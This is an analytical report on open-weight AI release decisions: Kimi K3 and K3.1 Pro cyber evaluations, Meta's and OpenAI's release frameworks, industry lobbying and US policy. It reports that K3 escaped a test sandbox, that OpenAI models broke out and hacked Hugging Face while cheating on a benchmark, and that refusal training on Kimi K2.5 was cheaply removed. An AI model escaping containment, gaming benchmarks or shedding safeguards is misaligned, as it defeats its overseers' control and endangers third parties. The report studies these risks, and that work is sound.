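On 23 July, four days before the weights came out, the British and US government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran two kinds of test.

Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 41 tasks use recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Each task measures a model's progress through a series of stages. The model first reaches the faulty code and crashes the program, then gains the ability to read and write the program's memory, then takes control of what the program does next. At the final stage, it can run any code on the target, which is called arbitrary code execution.

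The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and begins with the attacker already inside the network. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| | GLM-5.2 (Z.AI's open model, June 2026) | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
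|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it six or seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or carry out attacks.

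The security firm Irregular ran K3 on its own machines and reached a similar view. It reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 is the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that benchmark. K3 made progress on FrontierCyber, which requires original research on real targets, but solved none of its challenges.

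### How much the results can bear

The institutes called their work preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests, so their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. The network simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately included a route to the target. One success in ten attempts is also weak evidence, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

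Other features of the test could make K3 look safer than it is. The institutes tested K3 as Moonshot served it, but attackers who have the weights can retrain it on hacking tasks. The institutes also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most those models could do. That is the right way to compare ability, but criminals using an American service face its safeguards, while K3's safeguards did not stop anyone. The gap between what an attacker can get from K3 and from a more capable closed model is therefore smaller than it appears in the table.

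The tests covered hacking only. They give no information about whether K3 could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

The institutes' results did not affect the release. The institutes had no authority over the Beijing company, which published the weights on the date it had already set. In August, K3 escaped a sealed test environment during cybersecurity testing in Britain by exploiting a configuration flaw, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). The escape caused no direct harm, but the weights were already public by then.

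### Four to seven months behind

The risk K3 adds depends on what other models attackers could use, and UK AISI has measured how far open models trail closed ones. It matches each open model with a closed model that performs about equally well on the same tests, then counts the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might solve to those that need an expert, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. On the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The gap is therefore 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for open models released between January and September 2025.

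The researchers trust the short tasks more because they had many of them and only a few simulated networks. They also warn that the estimate does not predict whether open models will match the sharp jump in hacking ability made by the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. K3 had not matched that jump in July. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that its general ability was at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six.

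When an open model matches a closed one released ten months earlier, its developer can argue that it adds little risk because defenders have had ten months to find and fix flaws with the closed model. That argument is much weaker when the gap is four months. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each month and that a flaw takes a year to fix on average. With a gap of eight months, the middle of the old range, they would have fixed about 49% of the flaws before an equally capable open model arrived. With a gap of five and a half months, the middle of the new range, they would have fixed about 37%.

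One run of the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. An attacker could run V4-Pro about seventy times for the price of one Claude run, and so may not need the most reliable model.

K3 scored eight percentage points higher on ExploitBench than the best open model already available, and it completed six more steps of the network attack. The gain was real but small enough to defend as a single release. It also became the starting point for K3.1 Pro, which followed three months later.

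Some people think the alarm about such increases is exaggerated. Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3, a later Z.AI model that he considers equally capable, had been public for over a month without obvious disaster. A wave of serious software flaws then came to light in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted to being nervous about it. He cites an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user who opened it. He thinks this shows how much else an attacker needs, because someone still has to get victims to the page. That is a fair point about a single exploit, but it is less reassuring if models can also do the remaining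 steps, which the network simulation tests.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws the opposite conclusion from K3 in *Import AI 465*. He writes that most AI policy ideas assume a small number of companies that can filter requests and check who their customers are, and that neither control applies to K3's weights. Anthropic sells closed models, so Clark has a commercial interest in the argument, but he describes the institutes' findings on safeguards accurately. He also expects open weights to bring a boom in entrepreneurship.

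### What Chinese labs did before

Outsiders tested Moonshot's earlier releases, and did so late. The company published K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI tested it that month and released the results on 12 December. It found that the model was modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 but still trailed older American models at hacking. The delay mattered little in this case, because K2 Thinking was downloaded only a tenth as often in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had been.

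The independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5 in 2026 was more worrying. It was done by researchers from Constellation (an AI safety research centre), the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University, Imperial College London and five other institutions. According to *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written summary on the developer site dev.to, they found that K2.5 had similar abilities to GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused fewer requests about dangerous materials. They also found that it went along more readily with human misuse.

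One member of the team then spent about ten hours and less than $500 of computing power retraining the model. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 5%, and it kept its core abilities. It also gave detailed instructions for building bombs and making chemical weapons. For an open model, this matters more than the original refusal rate, because one person can quickly remove the protection that refusals provide.

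In a belated safety report based on its own tests, DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rating was much better when R1 ran with DeepSeek's separate system for screening risky conversations. That system is part of DeepSeek's service, so people who download the weights don't automatically get it.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to red-team their models before release, meaning that testers would try to make the models misbehave. As with the Seoul commitments, each company judges its own compliance.

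These labs have no common release policy. Z.AI has endorsed stricter thresholds for open models than for closed ones, DeepSeek reported its tests after the fact, and Alibaba has moved models between open and closed for business reasons. Until October 2026, in none of the cases had a Chinese lab visibly weakened a model because it was about to publish the weights.

### K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

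Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and again promised to release the weights later, by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their release on 5 November. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

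According to Moonshot's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during the extra training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the general data it used midway through training and to security tasks among the reinforcement-learning exercises. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding work.

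It then measured the difference on its own benchmark, built from recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and succeeds if it achieves arbitrary code execution within three attempts with the software's usual defences on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of the other models.

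| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's hacking benchmark |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released, with security data removed | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Moonshot's cut doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the model would otherwise have gained over K3, about a sixth. K3.1 Pro is still much better at hacking than K3.

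Moonshot's benchmark seems easier than ExploitBench, since K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but achieved code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks in Chrome's engine. K3.1 Pro's score of 81% therefore does not show that it matches the American models in the July assessment.

Moonshot justified the result by saying that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026) and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that few people examine.

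Open-weight labs rarely state and act on a release threshold like this one. Moonshot's threshold rises as closed models improve, regardless of how much damage a model at that level could do. The rule's three-month lag is also shorter than the 4 to 7 month gap that AISI measured, so a lab could follow the rule and still narrow the gap. The closed models that set the threshold have safeguards that K3.1 Pro loses once someone downloads it.

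The removal did change how K3.1 Pro compared with other open models. By Moonshot's numbers, the unfiltered model would have beaten DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on this benchmark and might have become the strongest open model for hacking. The filtered model scored below V4.1-Flash, which was already available.

### How well data filtering lasts

Refusal training teaches a model to decline to use knowledge that remains in its weights, so a small amount of retraining can restore access to it. Data filtering removes the material before the model learns it, so an attacker has to teach the model the missing subject, which takes data, computing power and some expertise.

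Research on small models supports the idea. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch without text related to biological weapons, then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining them on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models whose developers had added protections after training, and they matched unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. However, they could still use the missing facts when someone put them in the prompt.

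There are reasons to expect Moonshot's filter to be less effective. The biology models never saw the dangerous text, whereas K3.1 Pro inherits everything K3 had learned, including whatever let K3 solve a third of the tasks. Hacking also draws on the same understanding of code that makes a model a good programmer, while biological weapons depend on specialised facts that have little to do with most other subjects. The score rose from 33.3% for K3 to 81% for K3.1 Pro after Moonshot had removed the security material, so most of the gain must have come from general training. An attacker can also give the model published descriptions of an exploit or let it search for them.

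The K3 results may be an accidental version of the same experiment. The Decoder suggests that K3 could have been weak at hacking because, as American officials allege, Moonshot trained it partly on outputs from Anthropic's models, whose filters block advanced attack requests. If so, missing data limited K3's hacking ability in July, and three more months of training made up much of the gap. The allegation is disputed, and a simpler explanation is that Moonshot had not yet done enough reinforcement learning.

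Moonshot published a comparison of two versions that it trained itself. It would learn more about how durable the lower score is by retraining the released model on security tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before publishing it, and measuring how quickly the score returned to 90.5%. K3.1 Pro's size gives some protection, since a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters is expensive to retrain at length, but that cost would deter an individual far more than a state.

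### Why Moonshot changed course

Moonshot gave concern about misuse as its reason, and some of its conduct fits. The company traced where the ability came from, gave up part of it, and published a score (81%) that reflects poorly on its safety record. A company interested only in appearances could have announced the filter without publishing the score.

Foreign pressure had also grown since the summer. The July assessment had made public that K3's safeguards did not stop attacks, and K3's escape from its test environment brought more scrutiny in August. Meanwhile, the US government was accusing Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and copying American models. Removing security data would not answer those accusations, which have nothing to do with hacking skill, though a reputation for care might help a company that foreign governments were already watching. The public test results are the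 more plausible foreign influence, because Moonshot's response addressed the weakness they exposed.

Beijing also had reasons to want the change. Its draft export controls, which include a ban on malicious-code technology, appeared a week before the launch. That was too late to have caused the filtering, since Moonshot could hardly have redone the middle stage of training and the reinforcement learning in a week. But officials had been discussing limits on open models with Chinese companies since about June, so Moonshot may have known what was coming. A lab that expects to need an export licence has a good reason to show that its model falls outside the prohibited category.

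We can't tell these motives apart from the timing, since they all favored the same decision. The filtered K3.1 Pro still came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench, so Moonshot gave up little that paying customers would miss. A harder test would be a model whose dangerous and profitable skills could not be separated, or one that broke the three-month rule even after filtering.

This does not look like a lab cutting its safety checks to win influence abroad. Moonshot released K3 with few published checks, but it had commercial reasons to move quickly, and an open rival, GLM-5.2, was close behind. By October, the wish to be acceptable abroad had more likely strengthened the checks than weakened them. That effect depends on who is scrutinizing the models. The governments adopting them in Southeast Asia and Africa asked mainly about cost, language and data, while the attention to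 hacking came from the American and British institutes and from Beijing.

### The three questions

Outsiders made only a preliminary assessment of K3's hacking ability before Moonshot published the weights, and K3's launch materials and model card included no safety evaluation. Before releasing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot used its own benchmark to measure the model's hacking risk, and it reduced that risk.

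The July results could not have blocked K3's release, because the institutes had no authority over it and Moonshot had set no threshold. In October Moonshot had a rule, and the company changed the model before release. Whether it would have withheld a model that still broke the rule is unknown.

Moonshot gave research, innovation and help for defenders as its reasons for openness, and its licence suggests it also had commercial aims. It did not name influence abroad as a goal. City officials in Beijing promoted K3, and the launch fit the message Xi gave the next day, but there is no evidence that either shaped the decision to publish.

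## American companies' open models, release policies and lobbying

Meta and OpenAI, unlike Moonshot, named influence abroad as a reason for publishing their models. Both have also set levels of danger at which they would hold a model back, so their releases are a good place to look for conflict between seeking influence and preventing harm.

### Meta's case for Llama

The best-known early argument that open weights serve the United States came from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a July 2024 essay published with the Llama 3.1 models. Responding to the objection that open models hand American technology to China, he argued that closing them would not keep them from China, because China is good at espionage and a model's weights fit on a thumb drive. He said it would mainly disadvantage the United States and its allies. He preferred a strong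 open ecosystem in which American companies worked closely with allied governments and kept a lasting lead.

The espionage argument applies to China's intelligence services but not to other attackers. A state that steals a model usually keeps it to itself, while publication also gives it to fraudsters and small groups who could not have stolen it. Zuckerberg also gave commercial reasons for releasing models openly. Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, and he did not want it to depend on a rival's platform, as it had on Apple's.

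Before releasing Llama 3.1, Meta ran uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than without it. According to its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), 62 employees attempted hacking exercises, and pairs of volunteers drew up fictitious plans for chemical or biological attacks. Meta found no significant uplift in either study.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Days later, Meta announced that American defence and security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama, whose usage policy had until then banned military applications. The company soon made the same exception for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO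 and the EU's institutions.

The exception gave allies legal permission to use files they could already download. A company can grant such permission country by country, much as Beijing can grant export licences to WAICO members. But it matters only to users who respect the terms, and the Chinese researchers had used the files without permission.

### What Meta's framework allows and forbids

Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework in February, as it had promised at the Seoul summit. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. For each, Meta describes a disaster it wants to prevent and one or more "threat scenarios", the steps someone could take to cause it. In one scenario, a small group with little skill learns to do the laboratory work for a known weapon. Meta then rates how much a model would help someone carry out these scenarios.

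In April 2026 Meta replaced this document with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which also covers loss of human control over AI.

| Level | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Stop development. | Further development could contribute substantially to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one in a way Meta cannot mitigate. Continue only with proven safeguards. |
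| High | The model gives significant uplift. Do not release it, and work to reduce the risk to moderate. | Deployment could contribute substantially to a scenario. Deploy only if proven safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. |
| Moderate | Release. | Deploy. |

Meta's rule for high-risk models changed less than its heading, which went from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". Under both versions, a model has to come down to moderate risk before outsiders get it. Neither version bans open release as such, and Meta said in 2025 that it intended to keep publishing models openly.

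The word "uniquely" made the top level of the 2025 framework hard to reach. Meta defined it to mean that the scenario would not happen without this particular model. If a rival's open model could already guide the same group through the same laboratory work, Meta's model could still have counted as high risk but would not have reached the top level.

Meta also changed its baseline for judging risk. Its 2025 framework considered only disasters that nobody could bring about "with existing tools and resources". The 2026 version adds "but without access to general-purpose AI", so a danger stays within the framework even if other companies' models already make it possible. This partly addresses the risk that builds up over many small releases. Moonshot's rule for K3.1 Pro has the opposite effect because it is tied to the best closed models.

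The second framework is also more precise about testing. For hacking, Meta starts with simple exercises and gives the model ten tries at each. A model that succeeds on fewer than 75% in every category counts as moderate or lower. Any other model is provisionally high risk, and Meta will not deploy it until it has undergone harder tests. Breaking into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, for example, would confirm the high rating. Before publishing weights, Meta must also retrain the model on dangerous subjects to estimate how capable an attacker could make it.

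The standard for safeguards is weaker. Meta's illustrative minimum for biological weapons requires a model to refuse or answer safely on at least 80% of a set of dangerous requests, and on at least 40% when testers use common tricks to get round its refusals. Refusals also protect an open model poorly, as the cheap retraining of Kimi K2.5 showed. Meta does count people who can retrain the model among the attackers to expect, and says it may set a higher bar where a release makes misuse more likely.

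Meta's chief AI officer, or a director who reports to that officer, makes the final decision on each deployment. In August 2026 Zuckerberg said Meta's independent board would gain the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether releases meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This would be a stronger check than any the Seoul companies promised, provided the board can act before the weights are released.

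### Muse Spark, closed and then opened

By July 2025 Zuckerberg was less certain about openness, writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" as its models approached superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). When Muse Spark replaced Llama as the company's main model in April 2026, Meta kept it closed and used it mostly in its own products (Fortune, 2026).

In July 2026, Meta (2026) reported that when it tested Muse Spark 1.1 without safeguards, it could not rule out high risk in either cybersecurity or the chemical and biological area. It released the model after adding several layers of protection and judging that they reduced the risk to moderate. Meta's commercial reasons for keeping the model closed were as strong as its safety reasons, since it had spent heavily on its new AI laboratory and was starting to sell access.

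In August Meta moved back towards openness by publishing Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop and trained partly on the outputs of Muse Spark. Verdict reports that Meta assessed Glimmer for open release under its framework. In a 6,500-word essay published the same day as Glimmer, Zuckerberg opposed limits on foreign open models and said he wanted American ones "to be the best globally" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Nolan suggests that Meta also wanted to recover lost momentum, reassure investors and gain a political argument for government support.

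Meta then released a much larger model in October, a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the company gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. The model card included detailed results, and a full evaluation report was to follow "soon". The 2026 framework calls for a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". A short delay may satisfy that wording, but outsiders could not read the full case for release until the weights were already public and the release could not be reversed.

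The launch announcement does not make clear how the model passed. Three months earlier, Muse Spark 1.1 had needed layers of safeguards to bring its risk down to moderate, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the safeguards on Meta's servers. Either the open version was less dangerous than 1.1 before safeguards, or Meta judged that safety training alone was enough, which would be much harder to defend.

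Muse Spark Open also weakens the common reassurance that few people can afford to run large open models. Meta advertises that it runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, which most households can't afford but a small criminal group could. Hosting companies might notice abuse of a larger model, but they wouldn't see what such a group did on its own computers.

Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta kept its most advanced system, Muse Wonder, closed. The company now opens its second-best models and keeps its best closed. This limits the danger of each release and also protects the product Meta most wants to sell, so the pattern alone doesn't show which aim mattered more.

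### OpenAI's gpt-oss

When DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, OpenAI had not published the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then wrote in a public question session that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. In August, OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a permissive licence.

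OpenAI was explicit about its geopolitical reasons. Altman said he wanted the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States", based on democratic values. The company's announcement described American open models as a way to expand "democratic AI rails", and mentioned emerging markets and small organisations that could not afford closed models. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in open models, because developers who start with a free one may later pay for a stronger model from OpenAI.

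OpenAI had planned to release the models in mid-July. On 11 July Altman postponed the release, without setting a new date, to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. The models came out on 5 August, about three weeks late, and OpenAI published the safety work it had promised. Moonshot released Kimi K2 at almost the same time as the postponement, so OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve its models in response, but no evidence supports this.

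That work was *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Most safety tests measure a model as its developer ships it. The OpenAI researchers instead tried, as a capable attacker would, to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in two fields before anyone else could do so.

1. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests.
2. For biology, they trained it further on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web.
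3. For hacking, they trained it to solve security exercises while working as a coding agent.
4. They compared the altered models with OpenAI's closed o3 model and with the best open models of other developers.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below the "High" level of risk in both fields. Compared with other open models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached "High" in either field. The researchers wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

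OpenAI used two standards, and its "High" level deserves more trust than its comparison with other open models. The comparison is a marginal-risk argument, which gets easier to satisfy each time any developer releases an open model. The "High" level was the part of the study that could have stopped the release, because a model that crossed it would have been too dangerous to publish even if many similar models already existed.

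The study used OpenAI's computing power and expertise, so few attackers could have done better at the time, but attackers can keep working on the weights for years with methods that did not exist in 2025. The study also covered only two fields, and OpenAI was judging its own product, although outside experts advised it on the method.

OpenAI's caution did not visibly reduce its influence here. It wanted foreign developers to choose an American model but still postponed the release for safety tests, and gpt-oss-120b went on to be among the most successful large open models in Lambert and Brand's download figures. This was a fairly easy case, though, because the tests came out well and the open models were weaker than the closed GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later. Nobody has yet seen what OpenAI would do if a geopolitically valuable open model failed such tests.

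### Nvidia's chips and Amazon's cloud

Some American companies publish models mainly to sell something else. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, gives away its Nemotron models and much of the data behind them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia gains from every model that creates demand for its chips. This includes Chinese models that run on its hardware, so Nvidia's interest in openness extends beyond promoting American influence. DeepSeek's move towards Chinese chips threatens Nvidia more directly than Chinese models do.

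Amazon rents out computing power, and an open model gives customers another reason to rent it. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese open models.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, lists Nvidia and Amazon among twelve developers that have published safety policies. A published policy is weaker evidence than a study like OpenAI's, in which the developer attacked its own model before releasing it.

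### The letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter defending open weights, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Officials in Washington were then considering limits on Chinese models. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, France's Mistral and Germany's Black Forest Labs. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI were not among them, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*.

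The signatories argued that the world would judge American leadership by how widely AI spread through the economy, and that having a single leading model would not be enough. They said open weights would lower costs, increase competition and make customers less dependent on one supplier. They did not mention China. They asked the government for more computing power for researchers, shared data and evaluation tools, and urged it to avoid "premature restrictions" that might drive innovation overseas. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, while accepting action against unlawful copying of closed models.

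OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and Microsoft stopped adding names after more than 270. Signing committed companies to very little and did not require them to publish or test a model.

Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his reasons in a company post on 27 July. He denied ever wanting a ban on open models, called those without dangerous abilities "a public good", and agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control. He wrote that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He was more worried that authoritarian governments would build the strongest AI, openly or in secret, and he wanted tighter limits on chip sales and large-scale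 distillation.

Amodei's main disagreement was about safety. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He asked for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release, so that the question could be decided for each model based on evidence.

### Does openness make AI safer?

On safety, the signatories argue that defenders need models as strong as the attackers', and that outsiders can inspect an open model, find its faults and help fix them, as programmers do with open-source software.

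An incident that same month supports the first part. OpenAI models under test broke out of their enclosed environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack, the commercial closed models blocked their requests on security grounds, Axios reports, so they used open models on their own machines. The incident also supports the signatories' claim that closed models can fail in ways outsiders do not foresee. But it does not show that the defenders needed open weights, because a closed service that recognised verified security staff could also have helped them.

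The comparison with open-source software is less persuasive. Programmers can read source code to understand a fault, but nobody can read a model's behaviour directly from its weights. Volunteers' fixes to open-source software protect the users who install them, but when a developer fixes an open model, an attacker can keep using the old copy. The signatories concede much of this, writing that weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

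Outsiders can learn about an open model by testing it on their own machines, as Irregular did with Kimi K3, but only after the model is published. The signatories wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That rule is workable for a closed model, whose developer can add protections once harm appears, but protections added to an open model at that point would not cover the copies already in circulation.

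Zuckerberg takes the argument further in his August essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had a superintelligent hacker, he writes, almost no system would be safe, but if everyone had one, defenders would repair every system and all would be safer. This depends on quick repairs, but hospitals and small firms often take months to install updates, and an attacker needs only one unpatched target. Zuckerberg seems to accept this difficulty in the short term, since he proposes that labs give the government early versions of new models so that engineers can strengthen critical systems first, which amounts to a staged release. Meta's framework is also more cautious than his thought experiment, because it treats automated discovery and exploitation of serious software flaws as a route to catastrophe.

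The argument that open access helps defenders is weakest for biology. Amodei argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years even in the best case, and wider access to models would not speed up their manufacture. Zuckerberg answers that harmful compounds have been within reach of bad actors for decades and have rarely become a major problem. This is a fair point about motives, but it is based on a period when few people had the necessary skills, and a strong model could make those skills more common.

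For cyberattacks, the letter's claim may be right for some models and wrong for others, depending on how fast defenders can act. The signatories did not ask for testing before release, which is the only way to find out which models it is right for.

### The charge of self-interest

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubted both sides' motives and argued that everyone speaking against a ban had a business reason to do so. Axios made the milder claim that how a company makes money helps predict its position.

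| Company | Main income from AI | Open models | The letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Nemotron | Signed at the start |
| Microsoft | Cloud services and software | Phi | Signed at the start |
| Meta | Advertising | Llama, Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open | Signed at the start |
| Amazon | Cloud services | Ergo | Signed later |
| Google | Advertising, cloud services, closed models | Gemma | Signed later |
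| OpenAI | Closed models | gpt-oss | Signed later |
| Anthropic | Closed models | None | Did not sign |

How companies make their money predicts the early signatories well, but it is a worse predictor for OpenAI, which sells the same kind of product as Anthropic and took the opposite side. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared government control over releases in general. OpenAI had needed to work closely with officials before launching GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the same month the US government effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market. On this reading, the letter was partly about who decides what a company may publish, which the federal testing framework of August 2026 soon addressed.

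Anthropic has a commercial interest in limits on chips and distillation, which would slow its Chinese competitors, and in mandatory testing, which would burden it less than companies that test little. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warns that restricting access could favour large AI companies. However, Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models in American business, the measure that would have helped Anthropic's sales most directly. Forlini describes his opposition as long-standing.

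The companies' self-interest does not make their arguments false. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Fortune that Zuckerberg was out of touch but right about the importance of open-source AI. Self-interest matters more for what the companies left out. The text they agreed on, despite agreeing on little else, did not require pre-release testing, which costs money and can delay a product.

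### The three questions

Meta and OpenAI both assessed the risk before publishing weights. OpenAI's test was more convincing because the company retrained gpt-oss as an attacker would and published the results with the models, whereas Meta released Muse Spark Open before publishing its full report on the model.

The results could have stopped a release, since both companies had set thresholds in advance and OpenAI postponed gpt-oss to finish its tests. But each company judged its own results, and neither has announced canceling an open release because of a failed test.

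Meta and OpenAI cited influence abroad as a reason for releasing open models, and Amazon offered Ergo as an alternative to Chinese models. All three companies also had commercial motives. Meta and OpenAI still tested their models, but when companies lobbied together for American leadership, they asked the government to hold back on restrictions and did not ask for pre-release checks.

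## United States policy on open models, from the 2025 AI Action Plan to 2026

When American companies asked Washington in July 2026 not to restrict open weights, they were defending existing policy. The Biden and Trump administrations had both declined to restrict open models. Biden's officials thought there was too little evidence of danger to justify restrictions. Trump's officials also came to see open models as a way to spread American influence, and in August 2026 they excluded these models from the government's new pre-release review.

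### From monitoring to promotion

In October 2023 Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, for advice on open-weight models. The NTIA responded in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report judged openness by its marginal risk and concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting the models then available, but it did not rule out restricting later ones. It advised the government to collect evidence, check it against warning signs, and act if they appeared, if necessary by limiting access to the weights.

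This was roughly a stopping rule, but it depended on someone choosing the warning signs. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and his administration began promoting open models.

The United States set out its position on open models in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which is available as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan states that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, and "for that reason, they also have geostrategic value". It calls for the United States to have leading open models "founded on American values". It also describes the decision to release a model as "fundamentally up to the developer" and gives the government the job of creating a supportive environment.

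The 2025 AI Action Plan gave influence abroad as one of several reasons to support open models. It also cited start-ups that did not want to depend on a closed provider, businesses with sensitive data, and academics who need the weights for experiments. Its proposed measures for open models were all domestic, such as cheaper access to computing power and help for small businesses in adopting the models. The plan asked CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and elsewhere called for tests of frontier models for national-security risks, but it did not connect any test result to the release of open weights.

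The AI exports programme was the foreign half of the policy. On the day he published the plan, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the programme within 90 days. Groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers, including chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The government then gives diplomatic and financial support to the packages it chooses.

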